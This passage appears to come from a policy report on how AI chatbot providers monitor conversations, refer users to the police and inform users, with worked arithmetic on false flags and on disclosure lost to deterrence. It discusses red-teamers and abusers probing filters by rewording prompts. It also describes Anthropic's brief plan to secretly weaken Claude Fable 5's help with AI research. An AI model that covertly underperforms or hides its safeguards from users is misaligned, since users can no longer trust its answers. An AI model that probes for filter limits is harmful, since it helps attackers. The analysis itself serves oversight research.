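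Review afterwards makes protection depend on what people did rather than what they called themselves. A tester who reported her findings promptly would get her account back, while someone who collected dangerous answers and told nobody would have no claim. Longpre and colleagues argue that such a rule would help abusers no more than having no safe harbour. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less so for bans, because an attacker could use the time before a review to get more out of the model, and nobody can take back instructions he has already copied.

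A provider could deal with much of this by blocking dangerous answers immediately but delaying a permanent ban until a reviewer has checked whether the user reported a flaw. That would suit red-teamers, who can learn from a refusal. Engineers who need an answer to secure their own systems would still need verified access.

Neither half of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues drafted mentions reports to the police, which testers were less likely to face in 2024. A red-teamer checking how a model responds to a planned shooting may have to write like someone planning one. If her prompts are convincing, a reviewer might take her for a real danger and refer her to the police. A safe harbour written now could require the reviewer to check for a registered test first and, if the company still calls the police, to tell them about the test.

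## Weighing harms detected against disclosures lost

A provider that tightens its monitoring may detect a larger share of the dangerous plans users write down, but users may also write down fewer of them. Whether the provider detects more plans in total depends on the size of each change. No provider has published the figures needed to calculate this, but arithmetic with assumed figures shows which ones matter most.

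### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, 100 of which contain a real plan to hurt somebody. Its software flags 90 of those plans (a sensitivity of 90 per cent) and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand (a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent). Reviewers then recognise 90 per cent of the real plans among the flags and clear 99 per cent of the harmless conversations. All of these figures are assumptions.

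| Stage | Real plans | Harmless conversations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | About 100 million | 1 in a million |
| After the software | 90 | About 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 81 | About 1,000 | 1 in 13 |

The software classifies 99.9 per cent of conversations correctly, yet nearly all of its flags are false, because harmless conversations outnumber real plans by a million to one. Human review removes most of the false flags, but if the company referred everyone still flagged after review, the police would hear about 12 harmless people for each one with a real plan.

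Lowering the false-positive rate would do more for trust than raising the sensitivity. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, about 100 harmless users would be referred after review, rather than 1,000, and nearly half of all referrals would concern real plans. Raising the sensitivity to 99 per cent instead would find eight more plans, but the 1,000 harmless users would still be referred.

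Real reviewers would probably do worse than the example assumes. The conversations that software wrongly flags, such as dark fiction, bad jokes and furious venting, are also the ones a person is most likely to misjudge. Reading 100,000 conversations at five minutes each would take about 8,000 hours. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so it was handling more than 100 million conversations a day, and keeping up would have taken about 1,400 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. If reviewers in the example read only a fifth of the flags, chosen at random, they would find 16 real plans instead of 81.

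The assumed rates would produce over 1,000 referrals a day, but OpenAI made just over 200 in a quarter. Either real plans are much rarer than one in a million conversations, or OpenAI sets a much stricter standard before it calls the police. A stricter standard means fewer needless police visits but more missed plans, and nobody outside the company can tell how many.

Amazon has published a real example of the same problem, in training data rather than conversations. In 2025 the company scanned billions of pieces of public content for child sexual abuse material before using them to train AI models. Its software detected 1,098,047 possible instances, which Amazon removed and reported. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them and judged the other 99.6 per cent to be false positives. If "billions" means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged no more than about 0.05 per cent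 of what it scanned, which is lower than the rate assumed above. A company cleaning training data can tolerate this because no user loses an account when it deletes a picture by mistake.

The acceptable number of false referrals depends on what the true ones achieve. If one in ten of the 81 users with real plans would have carried them out, and the police stopped all of those, the referrals would prevent about eight attacks, with some 120 needless police contacts for each attack prevented. Many supporters of wider reporting would accept that ratio. But the calculation so far assumes that all 100 people keep writing down their plans.

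### A break-even rule

Call a user dangerous if he would hurt somebody unless someone intervened. Let s be the share of dangerous users who disclose their plans to the chatbot, and d the share of those disclosures that the provider detects. If every detection leads to a useful intervention, then:

useful interventions = dangerous users × s × d

Suppose the provider raises detection from d₀ to d₁, and disclosure changes from s₀ to s₁ as a result. The number of interventions rises only if s₁ × d₁ is greater than s₀ × d₀, which is the same as:

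s₁/s₀ > d₀/d₁

If a provider has 100 dangerous users, half of them disclose, and it detects 40 per cent of those disclosures, it makes 20 useful interventions. If it improves detection to 50 per cent and the same number of users disclose, it makes 25. If the number who disclose also drops from 50 to 40, it makes 20 again. A fall in disclosure of more than 20 per cent therefore leaves the provider making fewer useful interventions than before the improvement.

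Disclosure can also do some good when the provider detects nothing. The chatbot may calm the user down, argue against the plan or persuade him to see a therapist. Suppose that this is worth b, measured as a fraction of an intervention, for everyone who discloses. The condition then becomes:

s₁/s₀ > (d₀ + b)/(d₁ + b)

If b is 0.2, meaning that five people confiding in the chatbot does as much good as one intervention, the ratio is 0.6/0.7. The largest fall in disclosure the provider can accept then shrinks from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent.

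| Improvement in detection | Largest affordable fall, no other benefit | Largest affordable fall, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 40% | Any fall short of total silence | 67% |
| From 10% to 20% | 50% | 25% |
| From 40% to 50% | 20% | 14% |
| From 80% to 90% | 11% | 9% |

By this rule, it is easy to justify having some monitoring and much harder to justify tightening monitoring that already works well. The strongest supporters and critics of monitoring could both be right if the supporters are thinking of a provider that catches almost nothing and the critics are thinking of one that already catches most of what users write.

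The value of b is a guess. Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT fails to point users towards help about 9 per cent of the time in conversations about suicide. Users who are pointed towards help may not seek it either, since none of the people in crisis whom Ajmani and colleagues studied had contacted a helpline. On the other hand, b leaves out people who have violent thoughts but would never act on them. There are probably far more of them than dangerous users, and they also lose something if they stop confiding. Suppose there are 100 such people for every dangerous user, that they disclose as often, and that talking to the chatbot does each of them a hundredth as much good as it does a dangerous user. Including them doubles b to 0.4 and lowers the largest acceptable fall in disclosures in the example to 11 per cent.

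Known chilling effects fall on both sides of these limits. The Snowden revelations reduced sensitive reading and searching by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, which is within the limit for a provider raising its detection rate from 40 to 50 per cent. Crime reporting by Hispanic victims fell by more than a quarter under Secure Communities, which would exceed that limit. Neither study measured the behaviour of dangerous people, which the rule depends on.

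Disclosure and d can also change independently. A provider can improve its software without anyone noticing, and one widely reported arrest can frighten users even if detection hasn't changed. By the arithmetic alone, the best option would therefore be effective monitoring that nobody hears about. But users would then confide under a false impression, and the provider would lose far more of them once they learned the truth.

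### Whether the dangerous users fall silent

If only harmless users stop disclosing, the provider makes as many useful interventions as before. The loss is limited to the help that people no longer get, and the provider may have fewer false flags to review. If dangerous users are quicker than others to stop disclosing, a survey of all users will understate the damage to detection.

Monitoring may or may not deter people from disclosing plans to cause harm. Careful planners may read the provider's policies first and keep quiet, but someone who is drunk or jealous probably won't read them. The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported apparently didn't know that employees could read her messages, so better monitoring would not have deterred her from writing them before her arrest.

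Even people with professional reasons for caution reveal a surprising amount to ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user also had it edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI concluded from these reports that the effort was large, sustained and expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI described a similar discovery in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*. Its investigators started with AI-written social media posts and found a network behind them, including a supposed think tank in Israel with copied academic work on its website.

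These cases show that some sophisticated users keep disclosing, but providers' reports leave out operators who moved their planning elsewhere. Interviews with people who still use chatbots have the same flaw, because they leave out people who stopped.

### Whether abusers move to other models

For the provider, a dangerous user who leaves is as bad as one who stays but stops disclosing his plans. If a fifth of dangerous users moved to an unmonitored model, that alone would account for the entire fall in disclosure that the example allows. For everyone else, leaving could be worse, because a user who stays silent gets no help with his plan, while one who leaves may find a model that will help. A harmless user who leaves loses much less than one who stops confiding, since another chatbot can probably comfort her just as well.

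No study has tracked where dangerous users go after a ban or an alarming news story. The reverse-engineering hobbyists whom Koebler interviewed said they were moving to models they could run themselves, but they had a lawful task to finish and the skill to do it elsewhere. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI mentions people who respond to a ban by opening new accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. This is bad for enforcement, but it is also some evidence that bans don't cause a mass move to other services. These people could have chosen a service with laxer rules but came back, either because ChatGPT is better or because they didn't think of going elsewhere.

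How much displacement matters depends on what the user wanted from the model. The man with a grudge against his manager can learn when the car park empties by watching from across the road. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need the most capable model available, and will have no equally good alternative if all the companies that run such models monitor them. OpenAI seems to accept that refusal often only slows people down. Constantin reports that under its newest restriction, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even when the same detail is available elsewhere online.

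Because users can move to other providers, one provider's decision also depends on what the others do. If a single company announces strict monitoring, its dangerous users can easily switch. If every large provider does the same, switching is harder, but harmless users who are frightened by the monitoring also have fewer places to turn.

### Whether deterrence is a benefit

The break-even rule treats every dangerous user who falls silent as a loss, but some may give up their plans because they fear being caught, or because they can no longer get help with them. Let k be the benefit for each person who falls silent, again measured in interventions. Leaving out b for the moment, better detection now pays if:

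s₁ × d₁ + (s₀ − s₁) × k > s₀ × d₀

If k is 0.2, so that one in five of the people who stop disclosing their plans also abandon them, a provider that raises detection from 40 to 50 per cent can lose up to a third of its disclosures without preventing fewer harms overall. If b is also 0.2, so that the chatbot talks one in five of those who disclose out of their plans, the two benefits cancel exactly and the limit returns to 20 per cent. The argument about deterrence therefore depends on whether a dangerous person is more likely to give up a plan because he is afraid to type it or because he typed it and the chatbot talked him out of it.

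Deterrence is plausible for offences committed on the service itself, such as getting ChatGPT to produce an illegal image, because the user has to type the request. OpenAI seems to be aiming at this with the interventions it announced in November 2026. It is much less plausible that somebody who intends to stab a relative will change his mind because a chatbot has become a risky place to talk about it. The only study that comes near to measuring the net effect is Edwards's work on therapists, which found that laws making warnings mandatory were associated with more homicides. That suggests that, at least among patients, deterrence did not make up for the harm the laws did.

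### What the police can do with a report

Detecting a plan helps only if someone acts on it, so the formula needs another factor, a, the share of reports that lead to effective action. The number of useful interventions is then proportional to s × d × a. If a provider raises detection by lowering its standards, it will probably also send more false reports, and a may fall because the same number of police officers must handle more cases.

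The CyberTipline for child sexual abuse material has had this problem for years. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at platforms and at NCMEC, which runs the tipline. Officers were overwhelmed by the volume of reports, but their main difficulty was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports may each show a person uploading one illegal image, with nothing to indicate that one will lead nowhere and the other to a man who is abusing a child.

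Platforms are partly to blame for the time police lose on reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Many leave important parts of the report form empty or fill them in wrongly. They also report memes that are technically illegal but shared as a joke or in outrage, and often don't tick the box that would warn the police. The law also slows the police down. After several court rulings, NCMEC stopped opening files unless the platform had confirmed that an employee had looked at them or that they were publicly available, and many officers believe they need a warrant to open files without that confirmation. Human review by the company, which users find intrusive, can therefore save the police time when a child is in danger.

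According to Grossman and colleagues, constitutional concerns keep NCMEC and the police from giving platforms straightforward advice on how to write better reports. American courts may treat a company that searches on the government's instructions as a government agent, which could make its evidence unusable.

NCMEC judged only 49 per cent of the 2022 reports to be actionable. The rest lacked enough information or concerned viral images that many people had already reported. Estimates suggest that 5 to 7.6 per cent of American reports sent to the regional task forces that handle such cases lead to an arrest. One officer estimated that 3.8 per cent of the 2022 reports in his state led to the rescue of a child or to contact with a child being blackmailed over sexual images.

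These percentages are not failure rates, because hundreds of reports may concern one offender and some concern children who are already safe. Rescuing a child in 4 per cent of cases would be an excellent result for almost any kind of police tip. A federal employee compared the tipline to the 911 system, where nobody expects every call to end in a prosecution. Many interviewees, including some of the tipline's critics, thought it extremely valuable.

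Amazon's reports show how one cautious company can distort the whole reporting system. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. This increase is not evidence of an equal rise in abuse, because 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's scan of training data and contained no information police could act on. Only a little over 7,000 concerned users who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, published a researcher's complaint that the reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Amazon had ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, and for about six months almost nobody outside the company knew what the ticks meant.

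Software still finds a great deal that people would not report. When the European Union barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material in December 2020, reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Tips from the public clearly did not fill the gap. Many reports lead nowhere, though, so the number of children who went without help must have been much smaller than the number of missing reports. The exemption expired in April 2026, so reports may be falling again.

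For now, police can handle AI providers' referrals for violence more easily than reports of single images. There are few such referrals, and an officer can learn more from a long conversation than from one image, if the company sends the conversation. Referrals could become harder to handle if companies begin to report every doubtful case to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Tips from people who know the planner

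Detecting planned school attacks depends much less on software. In 2021 the US Secret Service published a study of 67 foiled plots to attack schools. Friends and classmates were most likely to learn of the plans, and their reports stopped many of them. School-based police officers detected the plot or received the report in about a third of the cases, according to *Report spotlights key common factor in foiled school shootings* (2021), a press account of the study.

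In 43 per cent of these cases, some students had noticed troubling behaviour and told nobody. Those plots still failed because someone else spoke up or the plan was discovered another way. The study covers only averted attacks, so it can't show how often silence let an attack go ahead. But people in these cases frequently kept quiet even when nobody was monitoring their messages, perhaps because they didn't want to get a friend into trouble or couldn't believe he meant it.

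Similar warning signs also produce many false alarms for human observers. About 70 per cent of the plotters had some symptom of mental illness shortly before somebody stopped them, 44 per cent had been bullied by classmates, and about half had shown a fascination with violence or weapons. Most teenagers with any of these characteristics never plan an attack. A classmate's main advantage over software is that she knows what the student was like last year and can ask him what he meant.

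Losing bystanders' tips could outweigh the gains from better detection. Suppose again that there are 100 dangerous users and the provider finds 20 of them. For half of the other 80, a friend or relative notices something, and 60 per cent of those people report it. Their reports identify another 24, for a total of 44. Now suppose the provider improves detection to 50 per cent without deterring any dangerous user from disclosing, and finds 25. If reporting by friends and relatives falls from 60 to 50 per cent, their reports add only about 19, so the total is still about 44 and the gain from better detection is lost.

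That calculation probably exaggerates the danger for AI providers. A student who hears a threat in the canteen can tell a teacher without using a chatbot, and monitoring doesn't discourage her from doing so. Monitoring does matter for someone who would have asked a chatbot first, such as the sister worried about her brother's threats, because if it deters her from asking, she may never call anyone. Providers could instead increase the number of tips, without anyone reading more conversations, by training chatbots to help such people decide whom to tell.

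### The missing outcome data

Providers mostly report what they did, not what it achieved. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises a February threat report from OpenAI that gives its results as banned accounts, including those of romance scammers and influence operations. A ban may have protected someone's savings or only delayed a scammer by a few minutes. OpenAI gives more detail about the effect of a Russian campaign, which it says seems to have reached relatively small audiences, so the harm prevented was probably small too.

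A Florida case is one of the few police referrals with a known outcome. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old man who began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. By the end of the month, his messages had turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff. The file left out ChatGPT's replies, but an officer who read the messages saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Deputies arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation with no prison term and no formal conviction.

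The referral looks justified, and it may have saved the woman's life. But she had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages the man had sent her directly, and she might have gone to the police herself. She might also have been too frightened to, since she had ended the relationship by telephone for fear of his reaction. Even with a guilty plea, no one can know whether he would have attacked her, so a count of arrests or convictions would not show how many attacks were prevented.

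Finding out how many plans a provider misses is even harder. In the example at the start of the section, the software misses 10 plans in 100 million conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 10 million unflagged conversations to expect to find one. That would be extremely expensive and a serious invasion of privacy. Providers can test their software with artificial threats of violence, but OpenAI points out that American law forbids testing models with child sexual abuse material, even if it is simulated. Providers therefore learn about many of their failures only when somebody has been hurt and the name appears in the news.

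False referrals should be easier to count, because the police usually know within days whether they found a real threat, a joke or a piece of fiction. But they would have to tell the provider, and experience with the CyberTipline is not encouraging. NCMEC asks officers to report what came of its tips, but the law doesn't require them to answer. A platform employee told Grossman and colleagues that everyone in the system was asking for feedback and nobody was taking it into account.

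OpenAI's first Community Safety Report could fill some of these gaps in early 2027. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but as Rijo notes, its commitment to share "meaningful findings" lets it decide what is meaningful. To apply the break-even rule, outsiders would need the number of flags, the share that reviewers dismissed, and what the police found after each referral. They would also need an estimate of how many people chose not to disclose something dangerous, which OpenAI can't get from its own records.

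## Telling users what is watched and when action is taken

A provider can tell users about misuse monitoring before they write anything, while they are writing, when it blocks a request or closes an account, and after it has reported someone to the police. Notice at each point has drawbacks as well as benefits, because honest and dangerous users read the same information.

| Kind of notice | What it can do for trust | What it can give away to abusers |
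|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Users can predict what the company will do and check whether it kept to its rules | Which details to leave out |
| Reminder during use | It reaches people who never read policies, while they can still choose what to write | That the current wording is close to the limit |
| Reason for a block or ban | An innocent user can correct a mistake and carry on | Which check caught them, so that they can try other wording |
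| Word after a referral | The user can dispute what the company told the police | That the police know about them, if it comes too early |

### What six companies publish about police referrals

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for a justified referral and checks how far six American companies disclose them. Most of the criteria come from rules that let professionals or communications companies break a confidence to prevent harm: the US health privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for psychotherapists.

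A referral that fails a "required" criterion cannot be justified, while one that fails a "presumptive" criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception the company has published in advance. "Recommended" criteria give users extra protection. Imminence is only presumptive, because requiring it would rule out referring someone who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a day.

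The table lists the companies whose public documents met each criterion. It has two columns of results because the companies' documents conflict, and whether a company meets a criterion depends on which document prevails.

| Criterion | Strength | Met if specific notices prevail | Met if general clauses prevail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | OpenAI | None |
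| Harm about to happen | Presumptive | OpenAI | None |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | None | None |
| A person decides, on facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts matter | Required | OpenAI, in part | OpenAI, in part |
| Police told only about danger to others | Recommended | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Only necessary information passed on | Required | Microsoft, in part | None |
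| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Notice of criteria and procedure beforehand | Required | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Notice to the user afterwards (part of the same criterion) | Recommended | None | None |

OpenAI's documents conflict on when it will share user data with the authorities. Its April 2026 post limits police referrals to cases with an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But its privacy policy, updated that September, also allows it to share user data with governments to protect its own rights or property, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. OpenAI does not explain which text governs a referral. A user who has read just the post will think OpenAI contacts the police only about planned violence.

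Cheon and colleagues analysed 27 documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, which they collected in October 2026. The documents were privacy policies, terms, safety notices and pages on government requests. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on eight points. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, and they settled the rest by majority.

In the first round they treated the general clauses as the real limits, and all three concluded that OpenAI had not confined referrals to imminent danger or to threats to life. They then decided that a notice specifically about referrals overrides a general clause, and judged seven points again. OpenAI's good results on severity and imminence come entirely from that change. Changing a rule after seeing the first results is normally suspicious, but the researchers report both versions. Under either rule,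 no company requires an identifiable target, publishes the facts that decide a referral or promises to tell the user afterwards.

The other five companies disclose less than OpenAI. In its consumer terms, Anthropic reserves the right to report users to law enforcement "at our sole discretion". Google and xAI reserve the right to disclose information to protect people's safety, but do not name the police as a recipient. Microsoft promises to pass on only "limited information", but the page containing that promise covers the whole company and may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot.

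The audit measured what users can find out, and companies' actual practice may be better than what they disclose. Anthropic's reviewers read the Florida woman's messages before the company reported her, although it doesn't promise in its documents that a person will make such decisions. But users can't rely on a safeguard that the company hasn't announced and could drop without telling anyone.

Companies have reasons to stay vague, since they can't foresee every danger and could be sued if a narrow rule misses an attack. But they are more precise about alerts. Meta tells parents that it will alert them if a teenager clearly refers to self-harm, that a person will check each alert, and that it will still send one if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Cheon and colleagues suggest a simple way to fix the vagueness about referrals by adding a sentence to the general clauses that says the criteria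 in the safety notice apply.

Publishing the criteria need not help abusers much. The researchers ask companies to disclose which facts count, such as a target, a weapon, a time or preparations, but not how the software detects them. Most people could already guess that naming a victim makes a threat look more serious. A fixed formula would help abusers more. If a company announced that it calls the police only when a user has named a target, a weapon and a date, an abuser could leave out the date.

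Worked examples would explain the rule without creating such a formula. Cheon and colleagues apply their criteria to several cases. They would not refer someone who angrily writes that he wants to kill "them" but has no means or preparation, but they would refer someone who writes that he will use his knife on a particular person tonight. If a user threatens his family and then himself, they would tell the police about the danger to the family and send the risk of suicide to crisis support. A novelist or an angry employee would learn more from a page of such cases than from the words "imminent and credible".

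### Reminders while people write

Few users read a privacy policy before telling a chatbot about something distressing, so published criteria for what is monitored and when the provider acts mostly reach journalists, researchers and unusually careful users. Providers can reach all users by showing a reminder in the chat.

ChatGPT already warns some users before OpenAI contacts anyone about a risk of self-harm. According to the OpenAI documents that Cheon and colleagues quote, if the software detects a serious concern and the user has named a trusted contact, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and any message to the contact does not include the conversation. OpenAI describes no similar warning before it calls the police, and a warning could be dangerous if it prompted somebody to act sooner.

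The best field evidence on reminders comes from r/science, a Reddit discussion group with 13 million subscribers. In 2016 the social scientist J. Nathan Matias tested the effect of posting a message at the top of discussions. The message listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and medical advice, and added that "our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion". The experiment covered 2,190 discussions over about a month, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, a review of such experiments, explains that the message was assigned to discussions at random.

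A notice that told people 1,200 moderators were at work raised the chance that a newcomer's first comment would comply with the rules from 52.5 per cent to roughly 61 per cent. It also increased participation by newcomers by 70 per cent on average.

A chatbot provider shouldn't expect the same increase. Many people avoid online discussions because other users may abuse them, and strict moderation makes it safer to join. A chatbot conversation has no other users, so a user who learns that employees may read it gains no such protection.

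Reminders also don't always improve behaviour. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, such as a reminder of what most people do or an appeal to empathy, before they used an imitation social media feed. None of the messages significantly changed how much participants engaged with harmful posts. This may be because they were general appeals that people saw on entering the site, while Matias's message listed concrete rules and mentioned who enforced them.

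Timing may matter too. In a randomised experiment published in 2022 by Matthew Katsaros and two co-authors, Twitter asked users who were about to post something offensive whether they wanted to reconsider. Prompted users posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than users who got no prompt. They deleted or reworded some of the tweets that triggered the prompt, and they also wrote fewer offensive tweets later.

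A chatbot could use the same method when a conversation becomes threatening, but such a prompt gives an abuser the most information. If it appears after one sentence and disappears when he rewords it, he can work out where the limit is. Twitter could accept this because a reworded insult is usually milder, but a reworded plan for an attack is just as dangerous as the original. A general notice at the start of a conversation that staff may read flagged messages would reveal much less, because every user would see it.

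### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

In June 2026, Anthropic restricted some requests without telling the people who made them. The case involved AI research rather than violence, but it shows how users react when a company conceals enforcement.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, filters for cybersecurity and biology openly sent risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as how to build the systems that train them, but Anthropic planned to make its help less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version of the model's safety document: "These safeguards will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected these safeguards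 to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the loss of access "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Lambert objected much less to the visible filters, which he found frustrating but within Anthropic's rights (in his newsletter Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*).

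Anthropic gave in the next day and said it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers who connect their own software to Claude a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right", a spokesperson said. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should have dropped.

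Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible one by trying different requests and seeing which get through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic explained that a hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). After making the safeguard visible, it warned users to expect more false positives.

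Honest users run into a filter more often when it is visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in one standard test of programming tasks, Fable 5's visible filters sent 20.9 per cent of attempts to the weaker model. Those tasks may trigger the filters unusually often, since Anthropic's early data showed no such switch in more than 95 per cent of sessions.

Hiding the safeguard also affected people whose requests it never touched. If about 3 requests in 10,000 secretly get a worse answer, a researcher who receives a bad answer can't tell whether Claude made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer. If the filter is visible, people whose requests weren't filtered have no reason to suspect that they were.

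The protest is weak evidence about ordinary users. It came mostly from AI researchers and developers, some of whom the restriction would have hindered, and nobody has shown how many customers left. Companies could also wrongly conclude from the episode that they should disclose less. Anthropic's critics learned about the hidden safeguard because the company had described it in a public document, and they might not have protested if the company had kept quiet.

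### Reasons for blocks and bans

Most of the evidence on whether explanations help also comes from Reddit, where moderators remove many posts and only some users learn why. In 2019 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal (*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*). They found that 37 per cent did not understand why their post was removed and 29 per cent expressed some frustration. Users who had received an explanation or read the rules were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again.

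Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert then studied how users behaved after their posts were removed, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. According to their summary, reproduced in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a thread on a forum for community managers, users who had received explanations had lower odds of further removals, and explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. If the same held for AI providers, a provider that bans too many accounts for staff to write each message could automate its explanations.

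Explanations may also influence people who read ones addressed to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) compared users who had seen someone else's explanation with similar users who had not, in two Reddit communities with 85.5 million posts over 13 months. Those who had seen one went on to post more. Chatbot users don't see one another's notices, but a provider could publish anonymised examples.

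Tom Tyler, whose theory of fair policing appeared earlier, worked with Katsaros and others to test it on social media companies. They surveyed Facebook users whose posts the company had removed and compared their answers with their later records. Those who thought Facebook had treated them fairly broke the rules less often afterwards, and a later study of Twitter users found a similar pattern. But the researchers did not assign fair treatment at random. Someone who broke a rule by accident may accept the decision and be unlikely to break it again, regardless of the notice.

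The largest study suggests that explanations work less well in serious cases. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. Longer, more elaborate messages were associated with more rule-breaking afterwards, and the association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for problems with an account. Messages that gave causal reasons were associated with less rule-breaking overall, so users may respond badly to the length of a message rather than to being given a reason. The study also can't rule out that moderators write longer messages to people they expect to cause more trouble.

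Zhou and colleagues also found that users were most likely to cut their posting sharply after a message from an anonymous moderation team and least likely after one from a bot. They suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, while an unnamed team seems impossible to argue with. However, they had to identify bots by their usernames, and bots may handle easier cases. If the pattern is real, a ban notice signed only "the safety team" may be a poor choice.

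All these studies are hard to apply to chatbots because fewer removals can mean that a user has accepted the rules or has learned to avoid detection. On Reddit, evasion does limited harm, since other people can still see and report the user's posts. On a chatbot, a banned user who opens a second account and writes more carefully would look like a success in the provider's records.

A provider can limit that risk by stating which rule the user broke and which conversation led to the decision, but not the exact words that triggered the software. A novelist could then recognise her chapter and explain it, or discover that someone else had used her account. A man planning an attack would learn only that the company had noticed, which he already knew from the ban.

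### The European duty to give reasons

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, meaning companies that store information at a user's request, to explain many such decisions. If a hosting service removes or demotes a user's content, suspends its service or closes an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction begins.

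The statement must cover:

- what the restriction is, and how long it lasts where relevant;
- the facts behind the decision;
- whether software detected the content or made the decision;
- the law or contract term that the company relied on;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The company must be as precise as it reasonably can in the circumstances, which gives it some room to protect its detection methods. It does not have to give a statement for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, apparently because lawmakers thought explanations would help spammers more than anyone else.

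It is less clear whether Article 17 covers a private conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, the catalogue of custom chatbots known as GPTs, a forum for developers, and the video generator Sora 1. The catalogue and the forum plainly host material from users. ChatGPT stores what users type, but it also generates the replies, which lawmakers did not have in mind when they defined hosting. OpenAI's report, filed under the Act's transparency rules, does not specify which of the five Article 17 covers. But OpenAI reports account terminations and offers a complaints procedure under the same law, so a European user it bans has good grounds to ask for a full statement.

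The report won't show how well those statements work. OpenAI counts warnings under the heading for suspensions of service, so a warning can look like a suspension in the data.

Even where it applies, Article 17 covers only restrictions. It gives a user no right to know that an employee read her conversation and dismissed the flag. It probably doesn't cover a single refusal, because refusing to answer neither removes what she wrote nor closes her account. It also doesn't cover a report to the police. Article 18 requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but doesn't require them to tell the user.

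### Word after a referral

A user visited by the police will usually work out that someone reported her, though she may not learn what the company sent. If the police look at a referral and take no action, the user may never find out about it. Nobody outside OpenAI and the police knows how many of the users OpenAI has referred are in that position.

Telling users when action is taken against them would let them correct mistakes. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer could object to the missing ChatGPT replies only because there was a criminal case. Someone the police decided not to pursue, without telling her, would not have that chance, even if her name stayed in a police file.

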